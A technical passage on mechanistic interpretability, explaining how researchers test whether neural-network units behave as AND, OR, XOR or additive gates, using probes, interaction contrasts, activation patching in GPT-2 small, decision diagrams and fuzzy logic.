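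## Testing whether inputs combine as AND, OR or a sum

Many claims about gates are based on reading a layer's activations, without any experiment that changes the inputs. A researcher records the activations on examples with and without "A and B", then trains a *linear probe*, a readout fitted to labelled examples, to tell the two groups apart. A probe can succeed even on a layer with random weights, so its success does not show that the layer learned to compute the AND.

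### Why a random layer already contains every AND

Unlike the designed layer for all pairwise ANDs, the random layer in a further theorem by Hänni and colleagues needs no planning. They draw every weight from a normal distribution and set every bias to 0. To read "x₁ and x₂", they add the outputs of the units whose weights on the two features have the same sign, and subtract the outputs of the units whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is present, the average outputs are:

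| Features present | Units with same-sign weights | Units with opposite-sign weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A lone feature produces the same average in both groups, because the weight of an absent feature has no effect on the output. When both features are present, the averages differ because weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Dividing the difference by 0.47 therefore gives the exact values of AND, on average. With 1,000 units, chance variation leaves the readout for a lone feature about 0.08 away from 0. This error is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of units.

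This layer is untrained, and nothing uses its ANDs. Shi and colleagues therefore place claims based on a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

### The debate about XOR

If a layer makes x₁, x₂ and their AND readable with dependable values, it also makes XOR readable, because

x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂)

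Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that a language model can represent the XOR of two features even when it has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks set out to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) but ended up agreeing. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, true and false statements about the locations of cities. Each statement began with the name Alice or Bob, and half contained "not". Probes on a middle layer detected every XOR that Marks tried, including "begins with Alice XOR contains 'not'", with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

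Marks found this hard to reconcile with the fact that, in practice, probes often work fairly well on new kinds of examples. Suppose a model represents a and "a XOR b" equally strongly. In training examples without b, the two are identical, so a probe for a will rely on both equally. When b is present, "a XOR b" becomes the opposite of a, the two contributions cancel, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

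Shah replied that a model probably represents plain features more strongly than their XORs, so the plain feature outweighs the XOR and the probe still works. Marks's plots fit this explanation. The largest direction of variation in the activations corresponded to the presence of "not" and the third largest to the name, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

One commenter suggested that the XOR is there because of interference. If the model writes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, that difference is an AND of the two features, which makes their XOR readable. Newgas's *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025) offers a related explanation. In the trained layer with two weight values, the groups of units that make AND readable also make every other function of the two inputs readable, so XOR becomes readable even if the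 model only needs one of the other functions.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their random-layer theorem could also explain Marks's result, but two experiments count against the simplest version of this explanation. When Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, the name and the "not" remained readable, but the probe for their XOR scored no higher than 75%. A probe that computes OR would score 75%, because OR and XOR differ on only one of the four input combinations. Another commenter passed artificial features through ten random ReLU layers and found the XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to sufficiently wide layers with sparse inputs and does not give a practical width.

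The effect may also be less general than Marks's experiments suggest. A reader who tried a similar test on a different model detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, and called the result preliminary. Others tested Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, and detected XOR with more than 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one point in training.

No model can make the XOR of every subset of its features readable. One reply used a theorem by Forster to show that doing so for n features would take at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features.

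### Four runs and one number

A stronger test switches the two inputs on and off in all four combinations and records the output f each time. The interaction contrast is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

It compares the effect of the first input when the second is on with its effect when the second is off:

| Function | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
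| Exact OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum, or ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| x₁ but not x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither (NOR) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The contrast alone does not identify the gate. "x₁ but not x₂" has the same contrast as an exact OR, and NOR has the same contrast as AND. Relabelling "on" as "off" for one input also reverses the contrast's sign, so a researcher should always report the four outputs along with the contrast.

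A ReLU unit that computes OR is even easier to misread. If its output is zero when both inputs are off and positive on the other three rows, its contrast is

(w₁ + w₂ + b) − (w₁ + b) − (w₂ + b) = −b

which is zero or positive, whereas an exact OR has a contrast of −1. An AND unit has a contrast of w₁ + w₂ + b. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the AND unit with a bias of −1 has a contrast of 0.4 and the OR unit with a bias of −0.5 has a contrast of 0.5. The OR unit therefore scores higher on a test that is supposed to detect AND.

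When both weights have the same sign, the contrast is never negative, whatever the bias, because ReLU is *convex*, meaning that its slope never decreases as its input rises. If c is the pre-activation with both inputs off, the four pre-activations are c, c + w₁, c + w₂ and c + w₁ + w₂. If both weights are positive, turning on the first input always raises the pre-activation by w₁, but from a higher starting point when the second input is on. The slope there is at least as steep, so the output rises by at least as much. If both weights are negative, turning on the first input lowers the output by no more when the second is on than when it is off, so the contrast is again zero or more. Weights of opposite sign give a contrast of zero or less, as in "x₁ but not x₂".

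If two inputs each raise the output of a ReLU network and the contrast is negative, a single ReLU unit cannot have produced that output alone. Later computation must cause the saturation. It can subtract the unit's output from a constant, as in the exact OR 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), or combine several units. A single unit with GELU, the smooth curve common in language models, can give a slightly negative contrast because GELU is not convex everywhere. For example, pre-activations of 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5 give a contrast of −0.02.

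The contrast also depends on the other inputs. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) gives x₁ and x₂ a contrast of 1 when x₃ is off and 0 when x₃ is on. If x₃ is on in half of the test prompts, the average is 0.5, which matches neither case. Averaging can also hide a gate, because equal numbers of prompts with contrasts of +1 and −1 average to 0, the same result as for a plain sum.

### Noising and denoising

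Researchers usually switch inputs inside a network by *activation patching*. They run the model on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and on a corrupted prompt, which does not. Then they copy a component's activation from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. *Noising* puts one corrupted activation into the clean run, and *denoising* puts one clean activation into the corrupted run.

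Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the two methods find different gates. The reason is easy to see in the toy circuits of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Two components A and B feed a third. They are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and s is their sum. The AND circuit computes ReLU(s − 1), the OR circuit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), and the adder computes ReLU(s). In the adder, B contributes 1.5 instead of 1:

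| Run | AND | OR | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Clean, with B noised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Noising either input of the AND changes its output, so noising identifies both inputs. It identifies neither input of the OR, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Denoising identifies both inputs of the OR, because restoring either one restores the output. It identifies neither input of the AND, because restoring only one is not enough. Both methods identify both inputs of the adder.

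Noising and denoising use the same four runs as the interaction contrast. Noising A leaves A off and B on, and denoising B produces the same state. The noising effect of A is f(1,1) − f(0,1), and its denoising effect is f(1,0) − f(0,0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the contrast, which is +1 for the AND circuit, −1 for the OR circuit and 0 for the adder. In a large network, the difference also includes A's interactions with every other component that changes between the prompts, because noising A leaves those components at their clean values and denoising A leaves them at their corrupted values.

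The labels also depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Swapping the two prompts swaps noising and denoising, so every AND becomes an OR and vice versa. This follows from De Morgan's laws, because if one answer requires both components to be on, either one being off is enough for the other answer.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss some of the inputs to a formula that mixes AND and OR. One example is "A and (B or C)", with all three inputs on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising B has no effect because C is still on, and denoising B has no effect because A is still off. Both methods miss C for the same reasons. For an exact 2-of-3 gate, both methods miss all three inputs.

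### AND, OR and adder connections in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort the connections in a real model, GPT-2 small. They searched for a *circuit*, a small set of connections responsible for a task, once with noising and once with denoising. They classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as adder.

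They used three tasks, each with pairs of prompts that differ in one word or number:

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected continuation | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Alice" |
| Greater than | The war lasted from 1517 to 15 | 18 to 99 | 1517 becomes 1501 |
| Agreement | Many girls insulted | themselves | "girls" becomes "girl" |

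To check the labels on the first task, they removed one or two connections of the same type into the same component and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two adder connections did clearly more damage than removing one. This supports the labels on average, but it does not show which connections belong to the same gate. For example, four AND connections into one component could form "A and B and C and D" or the sum of "A and B" and "C and D". Noising and denoising give all four connections the same label in both cases.

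Search methods that use noising can miss one or both of an OR gate's two connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which tests connections in turn and removes the ones that don't matter. It removes the first OR connection it tests, because the second still supports the output. Removing the second would then damage the output, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which connection appears in the circuit. EdgePruning uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. It also tends to keep only one of the two, and which one depends on its starting values. EAP uses a gradient to estimate each connection's effect while all the others stay in place, so it misses both.

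Which connections a circuit must include depends on how the inputs combine and on the standard used to judge the circuit. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's output on its own, and *complete* if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. A faithful circuit needs every AND and adder connection but only one from each OR gate. A complete circuit needs every OR and adder connection but only one from each AND gate, because removing one is enough to break the AND.

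Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, with between 100 and 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found with both kinds of patching damaged performance more than removing one found with noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The gap was largest for EAP. Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, two EdgePruning runs disagreed on about 90 fewer connections on average with the combined method than with noising alone, while two EAP runs disagreed on only about 5 fewer.

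Faithfulness hardly changed, except with EAP, where the combined circuits were clearly better. Circuits found with denoising alone were less faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these results make it hard to show a practical advantage over existing circuits, and they consider their contribution mainly theoretical.

Some of the labels are plausible given the components' roles. In the indirect-object task, AND connections into a component usually came from components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, received input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that track the previous token. OR connections nearly always came from components with the same function, which suggests they act as backups for each other. Adders often combined early and late layers and contributed the most to the output.

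The shares of the three types are less informative, because they depend on the search method. ACDC found almost equal numbers of AND, OR and adder connections. EAP found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning found few AND or OR connections compared with adders. All three methods examined GPT-2 small, so none of these proportions can be assumed to match the proportion of gates in the model.

The method can also mislabel connections when one search is stricter than the other, a problem Chen and colleagues call *misalignment*. Suppose a model has 30 AND, 30 OR and 40 adder connections. Noising and denoising should then each find 70. If the denoising search is stricter and misses 20 of the adders, the method labels those 20 AND because they appear only in the noising circuit. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to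 140. The method mislabeled adders as ANDs when the denoising circuit was much too small and as ORs when it was much too large. The errors were acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size, so Chen and colleagues matched the sizes throughout.

That solution can produce wrong labels. The noising circuit consists of the AND and adder connections, and the denoising circuit consists of the OR and adder connections. If the two circuits are exactly the same size, the method has to find as many ANDs as ORs, so it could not correctly label a model with 50 ANDs and 10 ORs.

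### More than two inputs

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and an interaction can involve any subset of the inputs. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University analyses the table of outputs for these combinations as a sum of AND and OR interactions. Fitting ANDs and ORs to an image network's output on masked images is an example of this approach.

Let v(T) be the output when only the inputs in the set T are unmasked. The method splits v into two parts, g for the ANDs and u for the ORs. For each set of inputs S, the strengths of its AND and OR interactions are

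I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) g(T)

J(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) u(N∖T)

where both sums run over every subset T of S, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and N∖T means all the inputs except those in T. For two inputs, I({1, 2}) is the interaction contrast of g, and J({1, 2}) is the contrast of u with its sign reversed. The output for any mask is a constant plus I(S) for every set that is completely unmasked and J(S) for every set with at least one unmasked member.

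This formula reproduces all 2ⁿ outputs exactly for any network, trained or not, so an exact match is not evidence that the network computes logical operations. The group's main empirical claim is that the description is *sparse* for trained networks, meaning that most interactions are close to zero and a few strong ones closely reproduce the outputs. Checking this directly takes 1,024 runs for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty.

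Even a sparse description may not be the only one. For ten inputs there are 1,024 outputs but 2,037 possible terms, counting the constant and counting single inputs once. The method chooses the split between g and u that makes the interactions small in total, but this does not always settle the matter. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has two equally simple descriptions:

x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₁ OR x₂)

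Each side has two terms of strength 1. One describes a plain sum, and the other describes two logical gates. The 2-of-3 unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) is just as ambiguous:

| Inputs present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairwise ANDs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Minus the AND of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three single inputs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minus the OR of all three | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
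| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both versions have four terms of strength 1. The first combines the inputs in pairs, while the second counts each input separately and has an OR term that subtracts 1 if any input is present. The unit works differently from both, since it computes one sum, adds one bias and applies one cut-off.

### How a test can mislead

The sign of the contrast can depend on the scale of the output. A language model first gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, a difference of z between their logits gives the leading option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here are three examples:

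| Logit difference for 0, 0; 0, 1; 1, 0; 1, 1 | Contrast in logits | Probabilities | Contrast in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 0.02, 0.27, 0.27, 0.88 | +0.36 |
| −1, 2, 2, 5 | 0 | 0.27, 0.88, 0.88, 0.99 | −0.50 |
| −1, 2, 2, 6 | +1 | 0.27, 0.88, 0.88, 1.00 | −0.50 |

In the first two rows, the inputs add up exactly in logits, but in probabilities they look like an AND in one row and an OR in the other. In the last row, the contrast has opposite signs on the two scales. For a perfect AND or OR, the contrast keeps its sign on any scale that preserves the order of the outputs, because three of the four outputs are equal. But if each input raises the output whether or not the other is on, some order-preserving scale always makes the inputs add up exactly. The choice of scale therefore needs a reason. One reason to use logits is that the components of a language model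 add their contributions to the residual stream, which is closer to logits than to probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examines the effect of such choices, including how to measure the output and how to corrupt the prompt.

The choice of cut-off for "no effect" causes a similar problem. If the outputs are 0 with neither input, 1 with either input alone and 1.3 with both, noising either input lowers the output by 0.3 and denoising either raises it by 1. The test classifies the inputs as an OR if the cut-off is 0.5, because the drop of 0.3 counts as no effect, but as an adder if the cut-off is 0.2.

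Interventions can also put a unit into a state that it never reaches naturally. Suppose that each input to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0.5 when its feature is absent and 1 when it is present. The unit normally outputs 0 when neither feature is present, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are, so either feature is enough to activate it. If a researcher switches features off by setting their inputs to zero, the unit outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so it appears to compute AND. Conmy and colleagues mention an argument that replacing activations with zeros or with their averages takes a model too far from the states it can actually reach. Researchers can instead copy a value from a run on another prompt. The component can produce that value, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it may still be incompatible with the rest of the run it is copied into.

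Finally, other components may compensate for the change. Suppose C computes "A and B", and a backup component becomes active whenever C is inactive. Noising A switches off C, but the backup takes over and the final output stays the same. A therefore seems irrelevant, although C cannot activate without it. Measuring C's activation as well as the model's output reveals the AND. Noising C and the backup together then shows whether the model depends on the pair.

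## Judging when a logical description fails

A logical description can pass the tests for AND and OR but still misrepresent the network. It may discard magnitudes that later layers use, present a numerical calculation as a set of decisions, require hundreds of terms, or hold for only one way of defining the inputs.

### What happens when units become switches

Calling a unit a gate suggests that only whether it is on or off matters. To test this, a researcher can replace all of the unit's positive outputs with a single value, such as their average, and measure how much worse the network performs.

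Replacing every positive output with 1 in the two-unit XOR network changes its readout h₁ − 2h₂ from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 1, 1 and −1, but a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right answer on every row. Replacing all positive outputs with a single value does break a network that counts features. Suppose u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) feeds ReLU(u − 2), which is positive when at least three features are present. Whatever value replaces the positive values of u, the second unit can no longer distinguish one feature from four.

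Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, made a related comparison in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh first fitted the linear function that best predicts the layer's output from its input. The size of the remaining error shows how nonlinear the layer's response to each token is. Balogh then used eight of the layer's 3,072 units as predictors, once with their actual outputs and once with only "on" (above 0.1) or "off":

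| Prediction | On/off values | Actual outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response among the 25% most nonlinear? | 79.2% correct | 78.8% correct |
| How large is the layer's output? | 22% of variation explained | 36% of variation explained |

Balogh concludes that the layer performs "binary routing of continuous signals", meaning that on/off patterns determine which tokens need nonlinear processing and magnitudes determine how much. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because always answering "no" would be correct about 75% of the time, and the eight units add only about four points whether their values are on/off or continuous. In the second row, switching to on/off values loses almost 40% of the explained variation. Both rows measure prediction, not how well GPT-2 would work if its units had only two values.

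Seven of the layer's units are on for most tokens. Another, unit 2123, cannot be a logic gate over those seven, because all eight are in the same layer and none is an input to another. Its activity resembles a NOR of the seven, since it is on for 94.7% of the tokens for which all seven are off and only 0.5% of those for which all seven are on. However, by Balogh's counts, all seven are off for only 19% of the tokens that activate unit 2123. The formula "at most two of the seven are on" covers 67% of those tokens, but unit 2123 is off for about a quarter of the tokens that this formula selects.

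Balogh also removed the layer's whole output and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Perplexity rose by 43.3% on tokens where all seven units were inactive and by 10.1% on tokens where all seven were active. Removing unit 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the model barely depends on this unit, even though its activity indicates when the layer matters.

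How often a unit counts as on also depends on the cut-off. The seven units are on for an average of 79.2% of tokens with a cut-off of 0.01, 50.9% with 0.5 and 23.4% with 1, which suggests that many of their outputs lie between 0.01 and 1. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 medium or large. However, Balogh looked at units in those models with the same index numbers as the originals, and matching numbers don't make units related, so larger models may still contain something similar.

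### Right rows, but too many values

Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, tested whether units are two-valued. They trained small ReLU networks on the complete truth tables of logical formulas, and the networks reproduced 98.7% to 99.9% of the tables without an error. The researchers then recorded every hidden unit's output on every row, rounded to six decimal places, and counted a unit as Boolean if it had at most two different values. Only about 10% of first-layer units and about 20% of all hidden units were Boolean.

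Li and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that such networks reason logically, but the test is strict. In the XOR network, h₁ fails because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2, even though the network gives the right output on every row of the truth table. Yet the test passes a unit whose output never changes. A unit that fails the test does not output the right values, but it may still be active on the right rows.

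In a second experiment, the researchers turned every unit into an on/off function and compared it with the inputs, their negations and all the two-input gates. Between 46% and 48% of first-layer units matched one of these exactly. When the researchers compared units in all layers with gates over the previous layer, 55–57% matched, but most of those matched TRUE, the function that is always on.

The conversion rule helps explain why. It counts a unit as on if its output is at least as large as its output when all inputs are 0. A first-layer unit with a bias of zero or less outputs 0 when all inputs are 0, and a ReLU output is never below 0, so the rule counts the unit as on for every input. It converts even ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which computes AND exactly, to TRUE. The experiment therefore can't show how many units compute AND or OR. A cut-off just above zero would have distinguished AND from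 OR.

### A ReLU layer that computes an integral

Modular addition works like a clock, where 7 hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found an understandable algorithm in a small transformer trained on this task, but they did not explain how its ReLU layer carried out its part of the algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) interprets such a layer as doing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles.

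A small designed network shows the idea. Each hour corresponds to an angle of 30°. To add a and b, a unit with phase φ computes

ReLU(cos(30°a + φ) + cos(30°b + φ))

and its output weight for the answer c is cos(30°c + 2φ). Let eight units have phases of 22.5°, 67.5° and so on, in steps of 45°. For 8 + 7, four of them are active:

| Phase | Activation | Weight for answer 3 | Weight for answer 4 | Weight for answer 9 |
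|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5° | 0.74 | −0.71 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| 112.5° | 1.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| 157.5° | 1.79 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| 202.5° | 0.74 | −0.71 | −0.97 | 0.71 |
| **Score** | | **1.48** | **1.28** | **−1.48** |
| **Score if every active unit outputs 1** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The correct answer, 3, has the highest score. Each unit contributes one rectangle, whose height is its activation times its weight and whose width is the 45° step between phases. In radians, the eight rectangles add up to 1.16 for answer 3. As the number of units grows, the total approaches the exact area, which for any a, b and c is

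(4/3) × |cos(15°(a − b))| × cos(30°(a + b − c))

The last factor is largest when c is the correct sum. For 8 + 7 and answer 3, the area is 1.29.

In the bottom row, the units are replaced with switches. Every answer then gets a score of 0, so the network loses all information about the sum. The phases of the active units cover half a circle, and the output weights double them, which spreads them evenly around the whole circle. Because the active units all have the same activation, their contributions cancel.

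A list of logic gates could describe this layer completely without showing its algorithm. Each unit is on for 66 of the 144 pairs of hours, so it could be written as an OR of 66 ANDs. That list would not show that the units sample a wave at regular intervals, or that the result is an area. If the network had 16 units instead of eight, the list would change completely, but the method would stay the same. *Modular addition without black-boxes* similarly objects to earlier work that ran the layer on every possible input, because the resulting table is not feasible for larger inputs and is no shorter than the function it describes.

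The designed network fails for numbers six hours apart, because their two waves cancel and no unit is active. With an odd number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and when a network uses waves of several frequencies, some can be strong where others are weak. The task alone does not determine the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds final digits partly with features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and a list of gates fits those features much better.

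### One short sum, 462 ANDs

A Boolean description can be correct on every row of the truth table but too long to use. A unit with 11 inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −5 has a positive output when at least six features are present. Writing this as an OR of ANDs takes 462 terms, one for each set of six features. None can be left out, because when exactly six features are present, only the term for that set is true.

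A *decision diagram* is a more compact form. It reads the inputs one at a time and branches on each, but merges branches as soon as the rest of the decision is the same. For example, the unit ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃) is positive when the sum is at least 1:

1. Read x₃. If it is absent, 3x₁ + 2x₂ must reach 1, which is an OR. If it is present, 3x₁ + 2x₂ must reach 5, which is an AND.
2. Read x₁. In the OR branch, x₁ alone is enough to turn the unit on. In the AND branch, the absence of x₁ is enough to turn it off.
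3. In the two remaining cases, the answer depends only on whether x₂ is present, so both lead to the same node.

The diagram has four decision nodes. It shows that the unit is a 2-of-3 gate over x₁, x₂ and "not x₃", which is hard to see from the weights 3, 2 and −4.

For the unit with 11 inputs, each decision node in the diagram represents the number of features found present and absent so far. The output is settled once either count reaches six, so both counts are between 0 and 5 while it is undecided. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 decision nodes.

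Borowski and Choi (2023), in *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, explain when such diagrams stay small. If the weights are whole numbers, each node only has to record the running total. If the absolute values of the weights add up to W, at most W + 1 totals are possible after each input, so a diagram for n inputs needs at most n(W + 1) nodes. With arbitrary weights, the number of totals can double at every step. Compiling a unit into a diagram is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Trained weights have many decimal places, and scaling them to whole numbers without rounding makes W very large. Rounding keeps the diagram small but may change the answer on rows near the threshold.

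Once the diagram exists, several questions have exact answers:

- How many input combinations turn the unit on? Counting backwards from the end of the diagram gives 1,024 of 2,048 for the 6-of-11 unit.
- Is the unit on more often than off? From the weights alone, this too is NP-hard in general.
- Do two units agree on every row? If their diagrams read the inputs in the same order and contain no redundant nodes, the diagrams are identical.
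- Which inputs are enough to settle the answer, whatever the others are?

Borowski and Choi approach the last question without building the whole diagram. They search for the shortest sufficient conditions first and stop when these cover enough cases. One of their units predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes in 1984. The unit has 16 weights and a bias, but it took 1,243 ANDs to cover every combination of votes it labels "Democrat". Still, three votes can be enough to determine the label "Democrat", and five can be enough for "Republican".

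Another unit separates handwritten zeros from ones in images of 784 black or white pixels. Its full list for one answer has 220,640 ANDs, though the first 65,176 that the search found cover 95% of all inputs. That percentage counts every possible pixel pattern equally, and nearly all of them look like noise, so it does not measure how many handwritten digits the conditions cover. Single conditions are more informative. In a unit that separates fours from eights, six pixels of one image were enough to guarantee the answer "4", whatever the other 778 were. A general description such as "detects fours" would hide this weakness.

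A long description is therefore evidence against a particular set of gates, not against Boolean descriptions in general. If k-of-n gates are allowed, the single condition "at least six of these eleven" replaces 462 terms. Ghoukasian and Kratsios acknowledge that majority gates are more efficient but leave them out of their circuits. English has no simple connective for majority, and they cite evidence that people judge statements with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than statements with "all" or "some".

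### One unit under different descriptions

Even with fixed weights and a fixed bias, a gate depends on what the researcher counts as its inputs. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can look like several different functions:

| Inputs | Apparent function |
|---|---|
| A present feature has strength 1, and all combinations occur | AND |
| A present feature has strength 1.5 | OR |
| A present feature has strength 0.5 | Always off |
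| Strength 1, but x₁ and x₂ always occur together | AND, OR and "x₁ is present" all fit |
| Strength 1, but x₁ and x₂ never occur together | Always off |
| Strength 1, and x₂ is present on every input | "x₁ is present" |

Splitting or merging features can also change whether and how a logical formula describes a unit. Suppose a unit computes "head and neck" as ReLU(h + n − 1). If a sparse autoencoder splits the head feature into left-facing and right-facing heads, l and r, the unit becomes ReLU(l + r + n − 1), a 2-of-3 gate. If the two kinds of head never occur together, "(l or r) and n" fits just as well, and only an image with both kinds of head and no neck would distinguish the two formulas. If a researcher instead merges heads and necks into one "dog parts" feature, the unit is on for some images with dog parts and off for others, so no formula over that feature describes it.

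If m rows of a truth table never occur, 2ᵐ different Boolean functions fit the remaining rows. Most possible inputs to the 16-input network that learned an OR of eight ANDs never appeared in its training data. Programs that simplify logic, such as Espresso, which Ghoukasian and Kratsios use, treat missing rows as "don't care" and fill them in whichever way makes the formula shorter. The resulting formula may be right, but its values on those rows were chosen to keep it short.

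The problem extends beyond weights, since formulas found by search depend on the available labels, and two different sets of AND and OR interactions can describe the same outputs. A researcher who claims that a unit computes AND should therefore state the features, the range of their strengths and the combinations tested. If the unit stops computing AND somewhere within the natural range of strengths, the claim fails even if it holds at 0 and 1.

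### Logic with degrees of truth

Another response is to keep the logic and give up the restriction to two values. In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The conjunction of x and y has the value

max(0, x + y − 1)

which is exactly ReLU(x + y − 1). If two statements have truth values of 0.7 and 0.6, their conjunction has a value of 0.3. If both have a value of 0.4, it is 0. What looked like an error for a two-valued AND is correct here by definition.

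The match also holds for more than two inputs. If every input lies between 0 and 1, applying the conjunction repeatedly gives ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), the standard AND unit. Ten statements with a value of 0.9 each have a conjunction of 0, because their shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1. Negation is 1 − x, and "if x, then y" has the value min(1, 1 − x + y).

In July 2026, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, presented a proof that the connection covers whole networks. They use Rational Pavelka Logic, which adds a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1 to Łukasiewicz logic. Every formula of this logic has a ReLU network that computes the same truth values. In the other direction, every ReLU network with fractions as weights and biases has a matching formula, provided that its inputs stay within a chosen range. Because a network's values can lie outside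 0 to 1, the translation rescales them with

x → (k + x)/(2k)

where k is large enough for the network and range in question. This sends −k to 0, 0 to 1/2 and k to 1. The added constants are necessary. In plain Łukasiewicz logic, a formula whose value never changes can only be 0 or 1, so no formula matches a network that always outputs 1/3.

The theorem guarantees a logical formula for every ReLU network of this kind, so the existence of a formula can't show that a particular network works logically. The modular-addition layer also has a formula once its weights are rounded to fractions, but waves and areas don't appear in it. The formula may also be very long, because the translation turns fractions into whole numbers and then replaces multiplication with repeated addition. Heiman and colleagues call it debatable whether people find fuzzy logic easy to process.

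### Networks that are Boolean by design

A more radical solution is to build a network for which the logical description cannot fail. In the model that Li and colleagues propose, each node selects two nodes from the previous layer and one of the 16 two-input gates. During training, each node has probabilities over these choices, which gradient descent can adjust. After training, the most probable choices form an ordinary logic circuit, in which every node has only two possible values.

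The model learned 97.1% of the truth tables without an error, slightly fewer than the ReLU networks. Both kinds of model trained on every row, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they handle unseen inputs. In a separate experiment, changing the curve that smooths the gates during training lowered the share of perfectly learned tables from 87% to 57%.

A description built from two-input gates can also need many gates. Li and colleagues prove that their model can represent any Boolean function, but the construction in their proof uses 32,767 gates for 11 inputs. Much smaller circuits exist for 6-of-11, but a single threshold unit is shorter than any of them.

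Ghoukasian and Kratsios learn a circuit first and then compile it into a ReLU network. In each round, their algorithm estimates which inputs most often change the answer when flipped, and finds a short formula over a few of them. It then combines this formula with the earlier ones by XOR to reverse their wrong answers.

The compiled gates are exact, but individual units inside them may take more than two values. For example, one unit in the OR gate outputs the number of features present, so the network can fail the two-valuedness test. Further training may also make the gates inexact. The researchers prove that the circuit will be accurate on unseen rows only under certain conditions, one of which is that the remaining errors in each round depend on few inputs, such as ten out of 1,024. On synthetic tasks, their networks did better than ordinary ones in several settings with little data and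 worse in others.

Both designs also need inputs of 0 or 1. Applying them to photographs or to the activations of a language model requires first deciding what counts as "present", which raises the problems of strength and choice of features again.

### When "on" and "off" are enough

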